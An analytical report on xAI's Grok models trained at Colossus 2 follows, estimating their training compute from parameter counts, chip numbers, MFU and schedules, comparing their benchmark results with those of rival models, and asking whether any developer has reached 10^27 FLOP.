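xAI's own models from Colossus 2 are easier to follow than its tenants', because Musk regularly posts their sizes and progress. By early December 2026, xAI had released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, had probably released Grok 4.7, and was testing Grok 4.8 on a limited group of users. Grok 5, which Musk has promoted more than any of them, was not out. The launch posts for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 give no FLOP totals. The available clues suggest that Grok 4.5 took no more training compute than Grok 4. The later models may have taken more, but there is no good evidence that any of them reached 10^27 FLOP.

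### Seven models at once

In April 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models* gives the release plan for the smaller ones. Grok 4.3, with 0.5 trillion parameters, came out in beta on April 17. Grok 4.4, with 1 trillion, was to follow in early May, and Grok 4.5, with 1.5 trillion, three weeks later. The article also puts the number of chips at the site at 550,000, but the capacity that SpaceX reported for the end of March was enough for only about 330,000.

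The blogger alby13 (2026) saw the range of sizes as research into how a model's abilities change with scale. Training several sizes at once shows a developer which gains come from size and lets it stop the less promising runs early, but it also divides the cluster's compute. At the 11% MFU in Nicolls's April memo, 330,000 Blackwell chips would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in two months for all seven models, half of what a single 10^27 FLOP run needs. At 40% MFU, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for one such run if the other six models used little.

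### From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.8

Grok 4.5 and 4.6 come from the 1.5-trillion-parameter model, which xAI calls V9-Medium. It had finished pretraining by late May, when the news site Coinlive reported Musk's first comments on the results. Its predecessor, V8, had about 0.5 trillion parameters and ran on H100-generation chips, while xAI optimised V9 for Blackwell chips.

xAI then gave the model supplementary training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen body of data. Much of this data came from Cursor and recorded how people work with its coding assistant. Musk posted that fine-tuning was under way and that RL would begin in a few days.

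Grok 4.5 came out on July 8, about six weeks later than the April plan. xAI seems to have skipped Grok 4.4, since SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) uses Grok 4.3 as the earlier version in its comparisons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Musk called the model "Opus-class", a reference to Opus, which had until recently been Anthropic's top model family.

Grok 4.6 followed on August 12. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places it in the same "1.5T-scale model family" and gives the same pretraining data cutoff, January 2026. xAI therefore almost certainly built it on the same pretrained model and improved the later training stages. Supplementary training ran longer and included data from as late as June. Grok 4.5 generated the example answers for fine-tuning, other models filtered out the bad ones, and the RL stage covered a wider range of work.

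For Grok 4.7, xAI moved to a larger model with 2.1 trillion parameters. Musk said in mid-August that the first phase of its training had ended and that xAI would next train it on SpaceX's own data, according to iProfesional's *Elon Musk anticipa que Grok 4.7 llegará en 10 días* ("Elon Musk expects Grok 4.7 to arrive in 10 days"). In early September he promised to release it in ten days, around September 12, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. xAI probably did release it, because November coverage of Grok 4.8 compared that model with Grok 4.7.

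Grok 4.8 is larger again. In September, Musk described it as a 2.5-trillion-parameter model trained with xAI's new C++ software (Schock, 2026, *Grok 4.8*). On November 10, he announced that pretraining was complete and reinforcement learning had begun. The News International quotes him as adding that the fine-tuning examples had needed a lot of cleaning. He planned a limited release to Grok Bot users that week, followed by one or two more weeks of adjustments.

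That period passed without a general release. According to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026), Grok 4.8 was still reportedly in beta testing on November 29, with no price or benchmark results. A rumour that it would come out on December 9 is based on a pale "9" in the corner of a teaser image. xAI had not confirmed the date by December 6, when Schock wrote about the rumour.

| Model | Total parameters | Pretraining finished | Status in early December 2026 |
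|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | by late May | released July 8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.5 trillion | by late May (same base) | released August 12 |
| Grok 4.7 | 2.1 trillion | by mid-August | planned for about September 12, probably released |
| Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion | by November 10 | limited testing |
| Grok 5 | 6 or 10 trillion | unknown | not released |

### Grok 5

Musk has changed both the size and the release date of Grok 5. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported that it would have 6 trillion parameters and be released in 2026. After Musk's April announcement, alby13 instead identified Grok 5 as the 10-trillion-parameter model, which would make it 20 times the size of Grok 4.20, the version then in use. Musk said pretraining the larger model would take about two months. Also in April, he posted that "Grok 5 is AGI" (artificial general intelligence),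 but he published no results to support this.

The best evidence that Grok 5 was being trained is SpaceX's registration statement. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company told investors in May that Grok 5 "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". SpaceX is liable for material misstatements in that document, so some training was very likely under way. The sentence doesn't specify the run's size, chip count or stage, and training may have only just begun.

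International Business Times UK reports that on November 10 Musk predicted Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5", an Anthropic model from September, within "2 or 3 months". That would be between about January 10 and February 10, 2027. Grok 4.5 was released about six weeks after its pretraining ended, and Grok 4.8 had already taken nearly four weeks. On a similar schedule, xAI would have to finish pretraining Grok 5 by around the new year to meet even the later date.

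It is unclear what happened to the 6- and 10-trillion-parameter models. If pretraining the larger one had gone to plan, it would have ended in June or soon after. Since then xAI has moved from 1.5 to 2.1 and 2.5 trillion parameters, which would be surprising if the 10-trillion-parameter model had succeeded. xAI may have stopped both runs, or finished one and found the model too expensive to serve or not good enough.

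xAI may also have restarted Grok 5. In May, when the filing described the model as already in training, Musk said xAI would use its new training software for it, although version 1.0 of that software was not finished. xAI must therefore have planned either to switch software partway through or to begin a new run. A restart would also explain why a model that was in training in May was still two or three months away in November. In that case, the Grok 5 that eventually comes out may have little to do with either of the models Musk listed in April.

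### Why parameter counts say little about compute

A model with 6 trillion parameters can take less training compute than Grok 3 did, because pretraining compute depends on the number of active parameters and training tokens. Musk's posts usually give only the total number of parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models vary widely in the share of their parameters they use for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, or 5.5%. Grok-1, xAI's first model, used about a quarter of its 314 billion. The table shows how much compute each model size would need with 30 trillion training tokens, about twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The last column gives the tokens needed to reach 10^27 FLOP.

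| Total parameters | 5% active | 10% active | 25% active | Tokens for 10^27 FLOP at 10% active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^25 | 1,100 trillion |
| 2.1 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 790 trillion |
| 2.5 trillion | 2.3 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 670 trillion |
| 6 trillion | 5.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 280 trillion |
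| 10 trillion | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 170 trillion |

Even the largest figure, for a 10-trillion-parameter model with a quarter of its parameters active, is slightly below Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. A developer can train on far more than 30 trillion tokens by repeating data or using text generated by other models, and compute rises in proportion. But a 6-trillion-parameter model with 10% of its parameters active would have to be trained on 18 times as many tokens as Llama 3.1 to reach 10^27 FLOP.

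xAI's own models show how poorly total size tracks progress. Grok 4 had 1.7 trillion parameters, according to the one published figure mentioned earlier, while the base of Grok 4.20 had only about 0.5 trillion. If both figures are right, xAI cut the total by more than two-thirds between one generation and a later one.

Grok 4.5's prices suggest that it has relatively few active parameters. xAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Grok 4. The price drop doesn't prove that Grok 4.5 has fewer active parameters than Grok 4, because newer chips and better software also lower the cost of running a model. But it is some evidence that Grok 4.5 was not unusually compute-intensive to run or train, despite its 1.5 trillion total parameters.

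### What the chips and dates allow

The hardware method can't give a good estimate of these models' training compute, but it can give an upper bound using the longest plausible training run and a generous MFU.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) says that xAI trained the model on "tens of thousands" of GB300s, which implies fewer than 100,000. Colossus 1 has no GB300s, which confirms that the run took place at Colossus 2. The run was small enough to fit in one of the site's blocks of 110,000 chips, so it is not evidence that xAI had yet trained a model across several blocks.

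The dates are less exact. The pretraining data ends in January 2026 and Musk reported the results in late May, so pretraining probably took no more than about 16 weeks. If xAI started pretraining Grok 4.7 when V9-Medium was finished, that leaves about eight weeks, because by late July Musk was already describing the new model as "better than our 1.5T in every way", according to tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7*. For Grok 4.8, xAI had just under 13 weeks, from mid-August to November 10, again assuming that it trained one model after the other.

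For the two later models, the table assumes 220,000 GB300s, the cluster size xAI designed its new software for. It compares the 11% MFU from April with the 40% achieved in a well-run training job, both measured against the chips' peak 16-bit throughput.

| Model | Chips | Longest likely pretraining | Compute at 11% MFU | Compute at 40% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 100,000 GB300 | 16 weeks | 2.7 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
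| Grok 4.7 | 220,000 GB300 | 8 weeks | 2.9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Grok 4.8 | 220,000 GB300 | 13 weeks | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 |

These figures could be too low. If pretraining for Grok 4.7 continued until mid-August, when Musk said it was over, its figures would rise by about 40%. If xAI trained in 8-bit numbers and still reached 40% of the higher 8-bit peak, every figure in the last column would double. The site also had more than 220,000 GB300s from the summer onward, so a larger run was possible.

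The figures are much more likely to be too high. The 11% MFU dates from April, when xAI was training V9-Medium, so the lower column deserves more weight for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 3. xAI was also running several models at once and testing new software, and it had tenants at the site from May. Power may also have limited training. Turbine emissions from April to July suggest an average supply of about 0.42 gigawatts for the computing equipment at Colossus 2, unless the grid added more. A run on 220,000 GB300s would have needed all of that power.

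The 40% column is also hard to believe because of the number of tokens it implies. With 10% of its parameters active, Grok 4.7 would need about 870 trillion tokens to use 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 50 times as many as Llama 3.1 was trained on. If it used 30 trillion tokens instead, 220,000 GB300s at 40% MFU would finish pretraining in two days. Developers don't usually use that many chips for such a small run, so xAI probably used fewer chips, ran them less efficiently or trained on much more data, and quite possibly did all three.

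xAI's description of its data does not point to an extreme number of tokens. In its launch post for Grok 4.5 it emphasised filtering, quality scoring and removing duplicates "beyond raw token volume". A developer that throws away weak and repeated text may still train on a very large dataset, but it has less material to start with.

Reinforcement learning (RL) adds to these totals. xAI had about six weeks for RL on Grok 4.5, between Musk's post and the launch. The company says its system let attempts at long tasks run for many hours while training continued on tens of thousands of GPUs. This means GPUs that finish early don't have to wait, but some attempts come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained on them.

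If 100,000 GB300s had run RL for all six weeks at 10–20% of their peak speed, they would have added 0.9 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding this to the lower pretraining figure in the table gives a total of at most about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4.5, close to the bottom of the range for Grok 4. A run with 30 trillion tokens, 10% active parameters and a smaller RL stage could have used as little as 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The true figure is probably between the two, and xAI's first major model from Colossus 2 quite possibly took less compute than its last ones from Colossus 1.

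Epoch AI's summary page is weak evidence for the same conclusion. It still listed Grok 4 as the record holder after Grok 4.5 and 4.6 had come out, so Epoch AI had either given the newer models lower estimates or not estimated them at all.

Grok 4.8 is the most likely of these models to have passed 10^27 FLOP, since it had the most time and chips. To do so, it would have needed an MFU of about 24% on 220,000 GB300s for the full 13 weeks, more than double the level in April. That is possible, since xAI had been working on its efficiency for half a year by then. But a 2.5-trillion-parameter model would also have needed to train on hundreds of trillions of tokens, unless an unusually large share of its parameters is active.

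### How the models compare with their rivals

Grok 4.6 put xAI close to the leading developers for a few weeks in the summer of 2026. Grok 4.5 had scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks into one score. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 scored 61, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described SpaceX and Meta as companies "long stuck in AI's second tier" whose new models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

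xAI's launch comparison left out another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5. That explains why iProfesional reported that Grok 4.6 came first on GDPval-AA, a test of professional office work. The longer model card includes Opus 5, which scored almost 100 points higher. The table gives results from the card for tests that outside companies ran.

| Test and tester | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Best rival listed |
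|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2, office work (Artificial Analysis) | 1526 | 1753 | 1849, Opus 5 |
| APEX-Agents, professional tasks (Mercor) | 47.1% | 57.5% | 60.6%, Opus 5 |
| DeepSWE v1.1, software engineering (Datacurve) | 54.0% | 65.9% | 74.0%, Opus 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, command-line work (Harbor) | 15.7% | 26.0% | 43.5%, Opus 5 |
| SWE-Marathon v1.1, very long coding tasks (Abundant AI) | 29.4% | 31.9% | 50.0%, Opus 5 |
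| Legal Agent Benchmark (Vals AI) | 12.9% | 15.8% | 11.7%, Opus 5 |

Grok 4.6 was strongest in office and legal work and furthest behind on long technical tasks. xAI chose which tests to publish, but the card includes several that Grok 4.6 clearly lost. According to The Standard, Cognition, the AI company that ran one of the coding tests, reached a similar verdict, placing Grok 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly behind Opus 5 and Fable 5.

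Small changes to a test can shift scores by more than the gap between two models. In July, xAI reported that Grok 4.5 led SWE-Marathon with 29%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 26% and Fable 5 at 24%. A month later, on version 1.1 of the test and with each rival running in its own developer's software, Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% and Fable 5 scored 45%, while Grok 4.5's score had barely changed.

Musk predicted in August that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". In November, when asked how the still larger Grok 4.8 compared with Claude Opus 5.5, he answered, "Not as good." He called the Anthropic model a masterpiece and his own "not yet incredible", according to International Business Times UK. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, after his forecast. But Musk has an incentive to promote his own models, so the admission is more believable than the forecast.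 Anthropic had also released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, the day before his November comments.

### Why test scores don't reveal the compute

Musk's remark does not show that Grok 4.8 took less training compute than Opus 5.5. Poor data, a less effective RL stage or mistakes in new software could have caused its weaknesses even if it took as much compute. The trouble with the fine-tuning examples suggests that data was at least part of the problem.

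Grok 4.6 improved a great deal over Grok 4.5 without a new pretraining run. On GDPval-AA, the rating rose 441 points from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, from 1085 to 1526, with a base model three times as large. Grok 4.6 gained another 227 points on the same base as Grok 4.5. About a third of the total gain therefore came from supplementary training, fine-tuning and RL alone, and those stages must also have contributed to the gain from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5.

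These later stages use compute, but the amount has little to do with how much they help. A few thousand well-chosen tasks in one field can raise a score more than trillions of extra tokens of general text. Data from Cursor is especially valuable for coding tests because it resembles what they measure. When one model writes training examples for the next, as Grok 4.5 did for Grok 4.6, the new model also benefits from compute that xAI had already used.

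Epoch AI's estimates from test scores don't help either, because they don't cover reasoning models such as these. Outsiders could narrow the range for Grok 4.5 or 4.8 only if xAI disclosed either the numbers of active parameters and training tokens, or the chip-hours and MFU.

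## Whether Colossus 2 can support runs of 10^27 FLOP and beyond

Colossus 2 has had enough chips for a training run of 10^27 FLOP since spring 2026. The run would take about 53 days on 220,000 GB300s (two of the site's standard blocks) at 40% MFU, or more than six months at the 11% MFU reported in April. A run of 10^28 FLOP would occupy the entire site for about five months, even after the expansion that Epoch AI projects for early 2027.

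### How long the runs would take

The table uses the chips' 16-bit speed. The two larger pools are Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site in June 2026 and its projection for February 2027.

| Chips | 10^27 FLOP at 40% MFU | 10^27 FLOP at 11% MFU | 10^28 FLOP at 40% MFU | 10^28 FLOP at 11% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220,000 GB300s (550,000 H100-equivalents) | 53 days | 193 days | 530 days | 5.3 years |
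| Whole site, mid-2026 (1.11 million H100-equivalents) | 26 days | 96 days | 263 days | 2.6 years |
| Whole site, early 2027 (1.82 million H100-equivalents, projected) | 16 days | 58 days | 160 days | 1.6 years |

Very long runs are a poor use of chips, even if nothing breaks, because hardware and training methods improve every year. A developer that starts later can end up with a better model on the same date. Epoch AI modelled this trade-off and found that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. All the 10^27 runs in the table are shorter than that. A 10^28 run stays within the limit only if the whole site works on it at 40% MFU, and in mid-2026 it would have had less than two weeks to spare.

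xAI wouldn't need to connect several blocks to reach 10^27 FLOP. One block of 110,000 GB300s would get there in 106 days at 40% MFU, without any training traffic between blocks.

The rows for the whole site are upper limits that xAI can't reach in practice, because tenants use much of the site. The earlier estimate left 150,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents for research and training in December 2026. At 40% MFU, that capacity would take 49 to 195 days to perform 10^27 FLOP, and xAI would have to stop all its other research during the run.

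Reinforcement learning (RL) would also lengthen the run, because it uses the chips less efficiently. If half of the 10^27 FLOP went to RL at 20% MFU, 220,000 GB300s would need 80 days instead of 53.

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. Once batches of data reach their largest useful size, the developer has to process more of them in sequence, and each takes a minimum amount of time. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that these delays would cap runs at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, far beyond anything planned at Colossus.

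### What 8-bit training would save

Training in 8-bit numbers could halve every training time in the table. The 220,000 GB300s would then finish 10^27 FLOP in 27 days, and the projected site would finish 10^28 FLOP in 80 days. The H100-equivalent counts are the same for 8-bit and 16-bit training, since both the H100 and the Blackwell chips are twice as fast in 8-bit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases the unit on the H100's 8-bit speed of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

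Training in 8-bit usually saves less time than the chips' higher peak speed would allow, because the network doesn't speed up by the same amount and the chips spend a larger share of their time waiting for data. DeepSeek-V3's training reached about 17% of the 8-bit peak. At that utilization, 220,000 GB300s would take 63 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, longer than a 16-bit run at 40% MFU.

The number format will matter more with Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. SpaceX plans to use them for its expansion through 2027, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in 8 bits as in 16, based on the figures in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. One gigawatt of Rubin chips at 40% MFU would therefore take about 57 days to reach 10^28 FLOP in 8 bits and about 250 days in 16 bits.

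H100-equivalents are a less reliable guide to training for Rubin chips because the conversion depends on numerical precision. A Rubin chip counts as almost nine H100s by its 8-bit speed but only four by its 16-bit speed.

### How the site compares with the growth trend

Colossus 2 has grown fast enough to match the long-term growth in training compute, but only if xAI devotes most of the site to a single model. The table starts with Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, and projects later runs using Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth per year. It also shows how many chips a three-month run of each size would need at 40% MFU and 16-bit speed.

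| Date | Training compute on trend | H100-equivalents needed | Colossus 2 at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 330,000 | 278,000 |
| July 2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 810,000 | 1.11 million |
| January 2027 | 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.8 million | 1.82 million (projected for February) |

On this trend, the largest run would pass 10^28 FLOP around May 2027. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold growth a year, which puts that date between March and September 2027. The date for 10^27 FLOP varies much less, from late November 2025 to early January 2026, because Grok 4 already used about half that much compute.

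*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a slower trend of 3.5-fold growth a year to twelve models released since 2012, and estimates that leading runs in 2026 use only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which was released in 2025, so it must be too low for the largest run of 2026, though it may be reasonable for a typical leading model.

The best models have often not been the largest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If training compute had grown fivefold each year, it would have increased more than fiftyfold over that period. A developer can therefore fall far behind the trend in compute and still have a leading model.

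### Whether any model has reached 10^27 FLOP

As of September 2026, Epoch AI had not credited any model with 10^27 FLOP of training compute. This is weak evidence that nobody has trained a model at that scale, since Epoch AI acknowledged in May that it has limited data on closed models released after early 2025.

The best-argued claim that someone has trained a model with at least 10^27 FLOP comes from Nesov, whose estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP probably applies to Anthropic's Mythos 5. In an earlier comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, Nesov gave a similar figure for Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. Both estimates assume that a developer in late 2025 could devote about 300 megawatts to pretraining, enough for 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either set of chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed.

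This calculation gives the size of run a developer could carry out, which may differ from the size it chose. The result also depends heavily on 8-bit training, because the same H100s would perform only 6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% of their 16-bit peak. For 100,000 H100s, Nesov's method gives 6 × 10^26 FLOP, about a third more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, which xAI trained on that number of H100s.

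Another reason for caution is that Nesov's estimate for Mythos 5 conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. Nesov thinks Mythos 5 probably took no more than four times the pretraining compute of Opus 4, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, an estimate it marks as speculative. That would limit Mythos 5 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, so either Opus 4 took more compute than Epoch AI estimates or Mythos 5 took less than Nesov estimates.

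Even so, some developer has probably passed 10^27 FLOP by now. A three-month run of that size needs about 325,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's estimates, that was 19% of the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025, 27% of Anthropic's and 53% of xAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the best models, could therefore have made such a run with much less disruption than xAI, and they have added a lot of capacity since.

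RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will publish, before June 1, 2027, a model trained with at least 10^27 FLOP. The developer's own statement decides the answer if there is one. Otherwise an Epoch AI estimate is enough, even one with the lowest confidence rating. If developers keep their figures private, the answer will depend on whether Epoch AI is willing to publish an estimate based on little evidence.

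### Where earlier projections went wrong

Forecasts of Colossus 2's capacity have been more accurate than forecasts of the models xAI would train there. In December 2025, Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, and expected Colossus 2 to have more than twice that capacity by the end of 2026. Twice Fairwater Atlanta's capacity is about 10^27 FLOP a month. At 40% MFU, Colossus 2 could already supply 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP a month in June 2026, half a year earlier than Lee expected. But there is no good evidence that xAI has used even one month of that capacity to train a single model.

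In other 2025 forecasts, xAI's training compute rose 40-fold or even 80-fold within about a year. Starting from Grok 4, that would be 2 to 4 × 10^28 FLOP. At 40% MFU, a run of that size would have taken 17 to 35 months on all the chips Colossus 2 had in mid-2026.

Multiplying several optimistic assumptions can easily produce such numbers. The next table reconstructs such a calculation and is not taken from any forecaster. It compares the assumptions with what is known about Grok 4.5, xAI's first major model from Colossus 2. The baseline is 100,000 H100s running for three months at 40% MFU, roughly what xAI used to pretrain Grok 3.

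| Factor | Optimistic assumption | Multiple | Grok 4.5 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | All 550,000 planned Blackwell chips | 14 | At most 100,000 GB300s | 2.5 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 2 | Unknown, assumed 16-bit | 1 |
| Length of pretraining | Four and a half months | 1.5 | At most 16 weeks | 1.2 |
| MFU | 40% | 1 | 11%, as in the April memo | 0.28 |
| Combined | | about 40 | | about 0.9 |

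Software that doubled the MFU would raise the figure from 40 to 80. The actual model probably used about as much pretraining compute as Grok 3, or less. Most of the difference comes from the number of chips and how well xAI used them.

The chip count was wrong because the 550,000 chips were still only planned in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for June 2026 corresponds to only about 440,000, and Musk didn't report 550,000 until September. Counting planned chips as working ones makes a run look much shorter than it would be. The News International's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches world’s first Gigawatt AI supercluster* reported in January 2026 that the site had just crossed one gigawatt. A gigawatt of GB300s could perform 10^27 FLOP in 23 days at 40% MFU, but the 278,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for that month would need 105 days.

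xAI also split its chips among several models. It was training seven at once in April, and it started renting out part of the site soon afterwards. Forecasters in 2025 also had little reason to expect an MFU as low as 11%, since xAI's results with Grok 3 suggested a much more typical one.

More cautious forecasts have proved more accurate. In autumn 2025, Transformer quoted former OpenAI researcher Rohan Pandey as writing that it would take time for projects such as Colossus 2 "to actually 100x gpt-4 compute", which would be about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. By summer 2026, Colossus 2 was large enough to complete a run of that size in about two months at 40% MFU, but xAI has not released a model known to have used that much compute.

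### Why xAI might choose a smaller run

**RL and experiments.** For the past two years, developers have often found better uses for their chips than a bigger pretraining run. According to Epoch AI, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until reasoning models appeared in 2024. They then found that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

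Epoch AI illustrates the saving with invented but plausible figures. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With the new RL methods, it could match that performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, about a ninth of the original total. This helps explain why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

The new methods need many experiments, though. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its final training run shrank. Leading developers use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final runs. A very large run therefore takes chips away from the experiments needed to make it worthwhile. The problem is worse for xAI, which has fewer chips left after rentals than its main rivals and has also been rewriting its training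 software.

**Model size.** A run of 10^27 FLOP also needs a suitably large model. For any amount of compute, there is a best balance between active parameters and training tokens. A model that is too small gains little from further data, and one that is too large sees too little of it. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the balance at about 120 tokens per active parameter for a mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time. With the usual formula of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, this gives:

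training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × (120 × active parameters) = 720 × (active parameters)²

The next table applies this to the model sizes Musk has announced. xAI has not disclosed how many parameters are active in each model, so the active share of one-eighth is an assumption.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Best number of tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 trillion (Grok 4.8) | 0.31 trillion | 38 trillion | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |
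| 6 trillion | 0.75 trillion | 90 trillion | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10 trillion | 1.25 trillion | 150 trillion | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

Developers often train a smaller model on far more than the compute-optimal number of tokens, because it is cheaper to run afterwards. But Grok 4.8 would need 14 times that number to reach 10^27 FLOP, and most of the extra training would add little. Of the models Musk has announced, only the 10-trillion-parameter one is the right size for a run that large.

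Musk's schedule for that model also fits a run of about 10^27 FLOP. He said in April that pretraining it would take about two months, and 220,000 GB300s at 40% MFU would perform 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 60 days. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that xAI planned a run of that size. At an MFU of 11%, the same run would have taken more than seven months, which could be one reason the model has not appeared.

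With about four times as many active parameters as Grok 4.8, the 10-trillion-parameter model would need about four times as much compute per input token. RL would also need more compute. In October, SpaceX was already looking for outside capacity to serve Grok users.

A developer can reduce the cost of serving a large model by using it to train a smaller one, a method called distillation, and offering most users only the smaller one. Epoch AI therefore doubts that serving costs were a major reason for GPT-5's size. But a developer that uses distillation still has to pay for the large training run.

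There is probably enough data for a run of 10^27 FLOP but not for one of 10^28. Nesov assumes that a developer can collect up to 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text. A 10-trillion-parameter model would need 150 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. xAI may have less data, particularly after the strict filtering it described for Grok 4.5.

A run of 10^28 FLOP would ideally use about 450 trillion tokens. Nesov suggests that a developer short of data should both repeat the data and enlarge the model. For 10^28 FLOP, that means training on the 200 trillion tokens one and a half times with a model of about 45 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 22 terabytes, more than the roughly 20 terabytes of fast memory in a GB300 rack. xAI would have to either spread it over several racks, which would make its answers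 slower and more expensive, or wait for newer chips.

The simplest objection to runs this large is that other companies would pay a great deal to rent the same chips. Google pays about $8,400 a month for each GPU it rents. At that price, 220,000 GB300s would earn about $3.2 billion in the 53 days they need for 10^27 FLOP at 40% MFU. The lost rent rises to almost $12 billion at 11% MFU, and a 10^28 run at 40% would forgo about $32 billion. For comparison, Gulf News reported that SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter, and Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million.

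SpaceX's forecasts suggest that it intends to rent out much of the capacity it is now adding. It expects revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion in December 2026 and to total $33–37 billion in the first quarter of 2027, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. That is an increase of $2.7 to $4.0 billion a month over December. If it all came from rentals at Google's price, SpaceX would need to rent out another 320,000 to 480,000 GB300s, about half to three-quarters of the 660,000 that Musk announced in September. The true number is probably lower, because Starlink is growing and rental prices are rising, but SpaceX may well rent many of the new chips to new tenants before using them for Grok.

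### Why a very large run is still likely

Some of these objections are getting weaker. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that developers couldn't keep increasing RL compute at the current rate for much more than a year. RL started from such a small base that tripling it added little to a run's total compute. Once RL accounts for a large part of the total, tripling it takes almost as much compute as tripling the whole run, so more pretraining becomes attractive again. Grok 4 had already reached that point if its RL took as many GPU-hours as its pretraining.

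The hardware at Colossus 2 also suits larger models much better than the servers at Colossus 1. A 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 5 terabytes even when stored in 4-bit numbers, and a standard server with eight H100s has only 0.64 terabytes of memory. The same model would fill a quarter of the memory in a GB300 rack, leaving plenty of space for users' conversations.

The decision also gets easier as the clusters grow. In 2025, OpenAI would have had to commit around half of its chips for three months to reach 10^27 FLOP. In June 2026, 220,000 GB300s made up about 40% of the combined capacity of Colossus 1 and 2. That share would fall to about 17% if SpaceX installs everything Musk has announced, which would bring its capacity close to the 3 gigawatts it forecasts for the end of the year. Even a company that rents out most of its chips could then spare 220,000 GB300s for two months.

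xAI may also have more to gain from scale than its rivals do. It has been behind in data and training methods, and it can build data centres unusually fast. Nesov argues in the comments on *My picture of the present in AI* that scale is all xAI can rely on. The record so far doesn't support this strategy very well. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result" with Grok 4, which was not clearly better than models trained with less compute. Its closest approach to the leaders came with Grok 4.6, which needed no new pretraining run.

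xAI has been writing its training software for Grok 5 to run on a cluster of 220,000 GB300s, which is better evidence of its plans. It would have little reason to do this if it meant to keep training on tens of thousands of chips.

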